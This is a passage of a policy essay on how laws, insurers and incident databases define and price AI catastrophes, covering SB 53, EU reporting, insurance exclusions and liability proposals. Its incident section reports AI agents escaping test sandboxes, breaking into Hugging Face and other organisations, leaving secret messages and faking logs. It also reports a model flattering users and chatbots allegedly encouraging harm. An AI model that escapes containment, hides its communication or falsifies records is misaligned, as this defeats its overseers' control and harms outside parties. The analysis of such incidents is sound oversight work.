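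Once the duties apply, authorities could receive a great many reports, because there is no minimum number of victims. If 2,000 hospitals used the same triage system and each had one death a year in which it probably played a part, the authorities would receive 2,000 reports a year, or about 38 a week. With a threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, they would receive none, and might never learn that one product had probably contributed to 2,000 deaths. In its draft, the Commission warns against a flow of reports that need no action, and it reads the fundamental-rights category narrowly for that reason.

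The European approach seems clearly better for spotting a fault that recurs across many hospitals, provided that somebody compares the reports. A national authority that receives 70 of the 2,000 reports may see only unrelated deaths. An authority can reasonably ask for a ten-page report after every death, but withdrawing a triage system from 2,000 hospitals after the first death might do more harm than the fault.

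## Insuring AI: missing loss records, correlated failures and proposed liability triggers

An insurer has to price the likelihood of a loss in advance, whereas a regulator can require a report after every death without knowing how likely the next one is. Because insurers lose money if they set the price too low, the AI risks they have agreed to cover, and the limits on that coverage, are fairly good evidence of how well their methods work for AI.

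### Exclusions and new cover

Most business policies don't mention AI. If a company's chatbot defames somebody, a general liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes the claim. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) was silent as of March 2026. The figure must be rough, because the same report quotes the view that many insurers have no data on their exposure. Its lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.

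Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk that writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* and AI Central's *The coverage gap* describe them:

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
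| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms are optional, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Some insurers want to go further. WR Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include a claim against a baker whose accounting software has an AI feature. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

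Approval of an exclusion doesn't mean that anyone has lost cover yet. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies. Both can be right, because policies change only at renewal.

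The ISO exclusions apply to claims of any size for harm caused by generative AI, so they don't show where insurers think an AI catastrophe begins. The limits on new cover are more informative. Trout and colleagues found policies designed for AI risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million, a twentieth of the property damage in SB 53's threshold.

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to cover AI explicitly. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes new clauses under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 that applies to AI. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

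That last exclusion is the closest these policies come to defining an AI catastrophe, and it concerns the accumulation of claims rather than the size of a single loss. AI Central reports a similar distinction from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model.

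Customers want more cover than they can get. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Nobody knows what the cover should cost, so it is unclear whether they would pay enough.

Work on worst-case AI losses has barely started. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published detailed cyber catastrophe scenarios with estimated losses. Trout and colleagues and a British parliamentary committee have called for similar scenarios for AI. Trout and colleagues also cite a Lloyd's Market Association survey, answered almost entirely by underwriters, in which nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey,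 only one business in five claimed to have mature controls on autonomous agents. The underwriters may have chosen unusually careful customers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What an empty record proves

Insurers usually estimate how often an event happens by counting past cases. If no event has reached the threshold they choose for an AI catastrophe, this method gives a yearly probability of zero, which would be a reckless basis for a premium.

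For this problem, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n years without an event, we can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. If the yearly chance p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

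The shortcut exaggerates when n is small, so these are the exact figures:

| Years without an event | Upper limit on the yearly chance, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

ChatGPT came out roughly four years ago. At this level of confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a catastrophe that happens more often than every other year. The yearly chance could still be 1 in 3 or 1 in 3,000. To show from the record alone that a loss has a yearly chance below 1 in 200, the standard for insurers' capital in the EU, an insurer would need about 600 years without one.

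Insurers can sometimes gather evidence faster by observing many policyholders at once. If 10,000 firms each use an AI system for a year and none has a major loss, the rule of three puts the yearly chance for each firm below 0.03%. But this works only if the firms' losses are independent. If the danger is a flaw in a model they all use, their 10,000 loss-free years are much closer to one observation than to 10,000.

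Replacing the models weakens the loss record further. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of developing an AI system, deploying it and learning from its use at about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear power plants. If a model has been in use for eight months, there are only eight months of direct evidence about it. If no events occurred in that time, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their average rate at 3 ÷ ⅔, or 4.5 a year.

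A clean record can also hide a rising risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 0.5% in the first year and doubled each year, to 1%, 2% and 4%. The chance of four clean years is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 93%. An insurer would very probably enter the fifth year having seen no catastrophe, although the chance of one that year would be 8%.

Some evidence about smaller failures is encouraging. Trout's company compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of usage from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. The company warns that three annual data points can't establish a trend and that the incident index mixes very different things.

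Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The same report argues that the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy for Air Canada in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A technology can cause fewer problems per use and still become more dangerous if people use it for more important tasks.

### One model, many policyholders

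Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. This reliance on a few suppliers can make an insurer's worst year worse, even if most failures have nothing to do with a shared model.

Suppose an insurer covers 900 firms. Each has a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in any year, so the expected loss is 900 × 1% × $1 million, or $9 million. Consider three versions:

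- Every firm's loss is independent of the others.
- The firms split equally among three models. Each firm has a 0.8% chance of a loss through some mistake of its own, and each model has a 0.2% chance of a flaw that hits all 300 of its users.
- All 900 firms use one model, which again has a 0.2% chance of such a flaw.

| | Independent | Three models | One model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
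| 1-in-200-year loss | About $18 million | About $303 million | About $16 million |
| Loss if a model fails | Not applicable | Just over $300 million | $900 million |

With three models, the 1-in-200-year loss is nearly 17 times as large as it would be if losses were independent, even though only a fifth of each firm's risk comes from the model it shares with other firms. The chance that at least one of the three models fails is about 0.6% a year, just above the 0.5% that defines a 1-in-200-year loss.

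The last column shows a counterintuitive result. With a single model, the insurer could lose $900 million in one year, but the chance is only 0.2%, so the 1-in-200-year figure excludes this loss and looks slightly better than if the firms were independent. An insurer that checked only this return period might conclude that its business was safer with every customer on one model.

The example is harsher than real life in some ways. Many application developers keep a backup from a second provider, and each provider offers several models that fail in different ways. A flaw may also harm only some users. But researchers have shown that some attacks work on many companies' models, so the three providers aren't fully independent. Switching to a backup helps if a model stops working, but it helps less if the model keeps running and gives bad advice that nobody notices.

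Changes in an AI model's behaviour can be correlated across users, because everyone who uses an updated model gets the same change. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

A court can also cause correlated losses without any new accident. If an appeal court ruled that companies are liable for everything their chatbots say, the expected cost of claims would rise on thousands of policies the same day. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. PCS's staff would have no event to number, because the losses would result from a judgment alone.

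Insurers also have to decide what counts as one AI loss. Suppose a software company sells an AI tool to 300 clients, and errors from one bad dataset cost each of them $100,000. The company's policy has a deductible of $100,000 for each loss and a limit of $10 million. The insurer pays nothing if these count as 300 losses, but $10 million if they count as one loss of $30 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify whether errors from a shared dataset count as one loss.

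### Cyber, terrorism and nuclear power

Insurers have covered new risks before without long loss records, as they did with nuclear power. By the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents occurred about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 400 would have taken about 1,200 reactor-years without a serious incident, so the insurers can't have relied on counting incidents. They employed engineers who inspected the plants.

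AI insurers could do something similar by testing systems instead of waiting for claims. They might measure how often an agent invents facts, pay specialists to attack it, or feed it corrupted data to see whether it stops safely. These tests are more useful for ordinary losses than for catastrophes, because a tester can quickly count invented facts but can't measure the frequency of disasters that have never occurred. The results also go out of date whenever the model changes, while a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

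The precedents are also less impressive because insurers agreed to cover only part of the risk. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) credits nuclear insurers with pricing their share of the risk well, but notes that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. Cyber policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. Insurers covered terrorism before 2001 largely because they hadn't thought to exclude it, and returned to the market only with government support.

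Insurers can cover a risk that has no loss records, but they keep the limits low. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and virtually none above that. SB 53's property damage threshold is $1 billion, so an event could be "catastrophic" under California law and still be small enough for insurers to cover, provided they hadn't excluded it.

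### Trout's "critical AI occurrence"

Several writers have proposed laws or institutions for the losses that ordinary insurance won't cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the American system for nuclear accidents. His trigger is a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes, or "easily could have caused", catastrophic losses. After one, the developer of the frontier model would be liable to outsiders on special terms:

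- Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was at fault.
- They could sue only the developer, and not, for example, the hospital or bank that used the model.
- The law would cap the total amount.

Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability. Trout argues that without such a rule, the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they will spend the least on avoiding it. A compulsory premium would turn a distant, uncertain cost into an annual one.

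Trout only outlines the trigger, suggesting that the criteria might include an amount of money, particular technical failures, types of threat such as biological weapons, and the people or objects affected, such as critical infrastructure. SB 53 resembles this proposal in combining thresholds with a list of dangerous behaviours. Trout gives no figures and doesn't say who would decide whether an event qualifies, a decision the nuclear statute gives to the regulator.

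His wording is also broader than the nuclear wording, which requires substantial damage beyond the plant. Three Mile Island did not meet that test, but somebody could well argue that it "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. But including near misses would make only a limited practical difference. Liability compensates people for harm they have suffered, so after a near miss the rule would help only those with smaller losses to claim.

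One objection to a cap is that it encourages carelessness, because the developer doesn't pay for harm above it. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays. If a developer worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its victims can't collect more than $20 billion, even if it is liable for all of it. An $80 billion cap with compulsory insurance would let them collect four times as much. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

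That answer is convincing in principle, but if private insurers will provide almost nothing above $50 billion, they couldn't fund a cap of $80 billion, let alone $200 billion. Trout expects insurers to pool their money and governments to take on the risks that remain uninsurable, so the proposal probably depends on a state backstop for the largest events.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also draws on nuclear law, acknowledges the objection that AI lacks the central control, physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events associated with nuclear weapons. It replies that the right comparison is with civilian power stations. This answers the point about weapons, but a power station also has a physical boundary outside which inspectors can measure radiation, and an AI failure may have no such boundary.

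### Weil's punitive damages

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor and one of its co-authors, for dealing with catastrophes whose damages nobody could pay. Courts would award larger punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, so that a developer pays for the expected loss from a catastrophe that nearly happened.

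Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $2 million of damage before engineers stop it. A court finds that the same failure had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from that risk is $100 million, so the developer would pay about that much on top of the $2 million. A small harm that reveals a much larger danger triggers the liability, so the developer pays while it still has money.

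The 1 in 10,000 probability is hard to establish. If one expert witness says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the award could be $1 billion or $10 million. The court would have no loss record to settle the matter, for the same reason that insurers have none. A defender of the proposal can reply that leaving the probability out means charging nothing for the danger, which is surely too low. Courts could also start with cautious estimates, since even a $10 million award is five times the actual damage in this case. I think this reply justifies some extra payment but leaves the right amount very uncertain.

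Punitive damages also make liability harder to insure, and Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether expanding them would do good overall. The set of new ISO forms that excludes generative AI also includes a separate exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A developer whose insurer used that exclusion would have to pay the award itself. This may be an advantage for Weil's purpose, but a small developer might go bankrupt before it paid.

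### State backstops

A backstop triggers when losses exceed what private companies have agreed to bear. Trout and colleagues describe the American nuclear scheme as having three layers: about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry, and the rest from the government. In a $20 billion accident, the government would pay about $6.5 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar European arrangement under the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from governments jointly.

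The middle layer would be hard to copy for AI. It works for nuclear power because many operators can share the cost of one accident. If the three main model providers had to raise $13 billion between them, each would owe more than $4 billion, and the one that caused the accident might be unable to pay. Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, which could fund safety research and put pressure on careless members. However, a pool of three members would be very small.

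Public money may also encourage risk-taking. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. But they argue that governments will pay for a large enough disaster anyway. A government that promises the money in advance can ask for premiums, safety requirements and transparency in return, but after the disaster it has little to bargain with. They note that the nuclear scheme has earned the American government a modest profit. Their argument seems right to me as long as the government actually charges, but politicians may find it easier to promise the money than to collect the premiums.

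*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme could cover larger losses than any other structure it compares, but has the weakest political prospects. No AI event has yet caused enough simultaneous losses to force governments and insurers to agree on a backstop, the way the 2001 attacks did for terrorism.

A backstop would also need to define the events it covers. If an AI agent makes an error, a bank's staff ignore the warning, and a faulty payment system spreads the loss, it isn't obvious that an AI scheme should cover the whole loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over which AI incidents qualify. A government could avoid some of these disputes by covering every large digital failure, whatever the cause, though that would cost more.

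### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would lose their money if a specified AI disaster happened. Trout and colleagues discuss a proposal by Weil and D. Reti, who suggest that such bonds could also show how dangerous investors think frontier AI is. If investors demanded an extra 4% a year to hold one company's bond but only an extra 1% to hold another's, regulators would have a reason to look more closely at the first company.

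The bonds' price would be informative only if investors knew something about the risk. AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, so an investor might demand a high return from all of them. Somebody would first have to inspect the models and estimate the danger, which is most of the work that insurers have yet to do. The bonds are also expensive, because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. They account for only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

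According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, no market for AI catastrophe bonds has formed because there is no accepted parametric trigger. A provider's outage is easy to measure, but its severity may not reflect the size of the losses. A six-hour outage early on a Sunday might cost very little. A model that ran for a month without an outage but gave thousands of firms the same wrong tax advice could cost billions, and a bond with an outage trigger would pay nothing.

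An industry-wide estimate of insured losses might work better, since investors already accept such estimates for hurricanes. PCS's definition of a cyber catastrophe already links losses by their cause, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. And if most insurers exclude AI from their policies, even a very expensive AI disaster will produce few insured losses, so a bond that depends on them may never pay.

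## Testing the definitions on recorded incidents

Insurers have recorded no AI catastrophe, but there are now some serious incidents to test the definitions on. None of the four cases below appears to be a catastrophe under SB 53, and the amount of harm is only part of the reason.

### The four cases

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused an outage that led airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone appointments. The outage is probably the best guide to what a large AI failure might look like, although it was not an AI failure itself.

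In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges in his complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that no other customer material was affected.

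Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

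The last case is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. At least eight American states are suing, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or others. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

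### The results

The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that a chatbot contributed to some of the alleged deaths. The entry on reporting the Hugging Face intrusion follows a California official's statement. The other entries are analysis, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Definition | CrowdStrike outage | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's three breaches | Alleged chatbot deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
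| SB 53, harm above the thresholds | No, because no frontier model was involved | No, far too little harm | No, far too little reported harm | Probably not, because the deaths were separate |
| SB 53, reportable incident | No | No, according to the state's emergency office | Apparently not | Probably not |
| EU serious incident | No, because AI didn't cause it | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if a chatbot led to even one death |
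| OECD AI disaster | No, because AI didn't cause it | No, but perhaps a "serious hazard" | No, but perhaps a "serious hazard" | No, but a "serious incident" |
| EM-DAT | Probably not | No | No | No |
| PCS, $25 million rule | Probably not, because the losses fell mostly on cyber policies | No | No | No |
| PCS, cyber rule | Probably | No | No | No |

The CrowdStrike outage would probably fall outside SB 53 even if a frontier model had written the faulty update and the losses had reached $50 billion. The engineers who approved the update would have been supervising the model, however poorly, and an unintentional error is not a cyberattack. The model also wouldn't have evaded anyone's control.

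A single death meets the European definition, but Article 73 may not require the provider to report the chatbot deaths, because a general chatbot isn't obviously a high-risk system. The provider would more likely have to report them under the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Lost business and lost property

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", and most of the harm in an outage is lost business. To see why this matters, change the facts of the CrowdStrike case so that an unsupervised frontier model disables the same computers in a cyberattack. They all work again within a week. With invented figures, the losses are:

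- $150 million for ruined equipment;
- $250 million for data that nobody can recover;
- $2.6 billion for cancelled flights, idle factories and missed sales.

The total is $3 billion, three times the threshold. But only $400 million, well below the threshold, is plainly damage to property or loss of property. Whether the attack was catastrophic depends on how much of the other $2.6 billion a court would count as property damage or loss.

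There are reasonable arguments for including it. The Act covers intangible as well as tangible property, and an airline that refunds a ticket has lost money it already held. The clause excluding lost equity value also supports inclusion, because legislators would hardly have needed it if a fall in economic value could never count as a loss of property.

The drafting history, however, supports a narrow reading that excludes lost income. The bill heard in July 2025 covered damage to "rights in money or property", which comes closer to describing such losses, but legislators later removed the reference to money. A missed sale is also money that the business never had. The narrow reading is probably somewhat more likely to win, at least for missed sales.

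The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Much of that was lost production at the company and its suppliers. If an unsupervised model had carried out the same attack, the loss under a narrow reading of "property" might well have been less than $1 billion.

In the Act's defence, a developer applies the definition mainly to possible future events and doesn't have to calculate an exact loss. A model that could ground the world's airlines could probably also disable hospitals or destroy valuable data, so the developer would have reason to treat the risk as catastrophic anyway. Leaving out lost business also keeps fairly routine outages from qualifying, such as a two-hour failure at a large cloud company, even though its customers might lose a great deal in total.

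That defence works well for risk assessments written in advance. It is less helpful after an attack, when a developer has 15 days to decide whether a catastrophic risk has materialised and most of the known losses are missed sales.

### Many conversations, one model

The chatbot lawsuits concern people who came to harm in separate conversations, at different times and places. Each conversation might involve the same model and the same flaw. SB 53 has no rule for deciding whether these harms are a "single incident" or many. As with the triage system used in 2,000 hospitals, many people could die before anyone noticed a pattern.

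A lawyer for the families could argue that the single incident was the release of the faulty model. The PCS rule for cyber catastrophes would support grouping losses this way, because it links them by cause wherever and whenever they occur. But the California wording makes the argument difficult. The harm must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed acts, which sounds like the conversation rather than the release. Legislators also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have suited a long series of similar harms.

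The list of behaviours is also an obstacle, because its closest items are murder and assault. Encouraging a suicide is generally a different crime from murder, and bad medical advice often isn't a crime at all.

Anthropic's three breaches raise the same problem in a simpler form. They happened at three organisations, but one company's badly configured tests seem to have led to all of them. The reported harm was small, so whether they count as one event or three makes no difference here.

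Supporters of the Act can reasonably say that it was not meant to cover this kind of harm. The British government treats slow, continuing harms from AI as a chronic risk and plans for them separately from emergencies, and California could do the same. Other laws already apply, and they don't require the eight states suing OpenAI or the families of victims to show that 51 people died in one incident. Adding chatbot deaths to SB 53 might also distract the companies from the attacks and weapons it was written to address.

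This is a good reason to think the victims have a remedy, but it doesn't help with detection. A developer that learned of 60 separate deaths linked to the same flaw would probably have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, unless it had also lost control of the model. Lawyers and journalists would have to find the pattern themselves, from cases in which the families happened to discover the conversations.

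### People and other software

Several failures contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. Its staff missed and failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. Hugging Face's own software also had flaws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

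Under SB 53, the question is whether the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "materially contributed" to the harm, not how much of the harm to attribute to the models. OpenAI's mistakes in testing its models are part of how it used them, so they strengthen the case for a material contribution. Hugging Face's flaws don't rule it out, because a contribution can be material without being the only cause.

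The British Columbia shooting is a much harder case. A person decided to attack a school and did so. The reported allegation is that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's activity on ChatGPT, which is different from helping to plan a shooting. A court might find that the company should have warned the police without finding that deploying ChatGPT materially contributed to the deaths. SB 53's definition also requires the model to have done one of the things on its list.

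The test is also all-or-nothing, because the Act has no way to divide deaths between a model and the people who used it. Suppose attackers use a model's expert help to release a pathogen and kill 60 people, and would have killed 45 without it. All 60 deaths seem to count towards the threshold if the help was material, although the model added only 15, and none count if it wasn't.

Courts often deal with mixed causes, for example when a factory's pollution and a worker's smoking may both have contributed to a cancer, so judges would have experience to draw on in interpreting "materially". A developer assessing a future risk doesn't need to calculate a percentage. If it thinks a model could give a terrorist real help, it can treat the contribution as material and publish its assessment. This is usually sensible because the resulting duties are so light.

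Getting evidence is a bigger problem than interpreting the wording of the definitions. After an incident, most of the records that would show what the model did belong to its developer. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Outsiders who can't see the records can't easily show a material contribution or rule one out.

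### A grave warning with little damage

Hundreds of agents attacked another company without human instruction, and nobody was hurt. The damage was small partly because the agents were looking for test answers. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Under every harm-based threshold in the table, the intrusion would be classified the same way as a minor burglary, even though agents with the same access and a different aim might have done far more harm.

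SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents. One kind, in which a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, must be reported even if it causes no harm. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His statement is the closest thing to an official ruling on any of the four cases, though it wouldn't bind a court.

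The best published legal analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), is less definite. It was written in July, when OpenAI had released few details, and examines three conditions the incident would have to meet.

One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide their actions. A month later, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the condition considerably easier to establish.

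The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke the deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business.

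The last condition is that the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. However, an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the behaviours in the Act's definition. Someone who learned that agents would carry out such an attack together and conceal it could reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of a much worse one.

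Snow gave his view 16 days before the reports on the agents' behaviour came out. The argument for reporting is stronger now, but the incident might still not meet the condition about catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft would have been simpler to apply because it covered any loss of control that damaged property. Under that draft, OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's systems counted as damage.

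A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This position has some merit. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were not 80 successful attacks. In one alleged case on 20 September, an agent got out of its test environment and used an outside chatbot. If the office received a report of every such case, it might pay less attention to the one about Hugging Face.

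The state has other ways to learn about these risks. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages the danger of a model circumventing oversight. Its summaries to the emergency office, normally sent every three months, could also include a near miss that didn't qualify as an incident. But the company writes the assessment, so the state may learn only about what the company chose to examine.

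Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that SB 53 puts the conditions in the wrong order. The government wants incident reports so that it can find out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it was, but the developer has to reach conclusions on both questions before it knows whether it must report. They point out that New York and Illinois have the same problem because they define a critical safety incident in the same way.

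Companies have disclosed incidents inconsistently when they had no duty to do so. When California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of its 80 or more loss-of-control incidents, so about two-thirds were not public. We know about the Hugging Face intrusion partly because the victim detected it and announced it first.

The Attorney General sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, neither of which required him to show a catastrophe. Public nuisance covers interference with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people, with no minimum number of victims. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. The civil penalties would be fairly small unless the court counted many violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total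 $400,000. The penalty for a single serious violation of SB 53 could be more than twice that. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more to the company.

Nearly everyone involved now wants a wider rule. Engadget reports that OpenAI has proposed monitoring models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit that description. CalMatters reports that the governor's expert panel has recommended more incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Neither proposal depends on the number of casualties.

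### Grading AI incidents by severity

A scale could record smaller harms that a single threshold misses. The most developed one for AI belongs to the AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The tracker uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, and to score each incident's harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). It scores different types of harm separately, such as physical injury, financial loss and violations of rights. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* states that the scale adapts Georgetown University's taxonomy of AI harms and adds numerical criteria.

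In the tracker, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm of several types has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to MIT. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year from 2021 to 2025.

These are counts of reports, so they have the same weakness as EM-DAT's early disaster figures. Journalists write more about AI than they did in 2012, and some of the increase must come from that. The figures also don't adjust for the growing use of AI.

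Incident totals are also hard to interpret because every entry counts equally, whether it concerns one forged voice recording or a death. Between May and July 2026, the database's editors added 148 entries, numbered 1471 to 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026). The new entries include attacks by agents, faked images of people and disputes over layoffs. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, told TIME that lumping such different technologies together makes it very difficult to see patterns.

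### How far two experts agree

The scores are less useful because reviewers don't agree closely on them. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same ten incidents, giving each one ten scores for different types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, usually called "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

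The measure, called quadratic weighted kappa, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between two reviewers' scores, so scores of 2 and 5 are penalised nine times as much as scores of 3 and 4. The researchers add up the penalties, divide by the total they would expect from chance, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0.31 therefore means the reviewers' weighted disagreement was 69% of what they would expect from chance.

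The score may overstate the disagreement. Most AI incidents cause only one or two types of harm, so many of the 100 pairs of ratings were presumably "negligible" on both sides. When nearly all ratings are the same, reviewers will often agree by chance, and a few differences can lower the score sharply. The true figure could also be quite different, since there were only ten incidents and two reviewers.

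MIT then compared eight language models' scores with those the reviewers settled on after discussion. On severity, several models matched the settled scores at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to classify thousands of reports cheaply, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. The comparison also slightly favours the models, since scores agreed after discussion are probably easier to match than one person's first impression.

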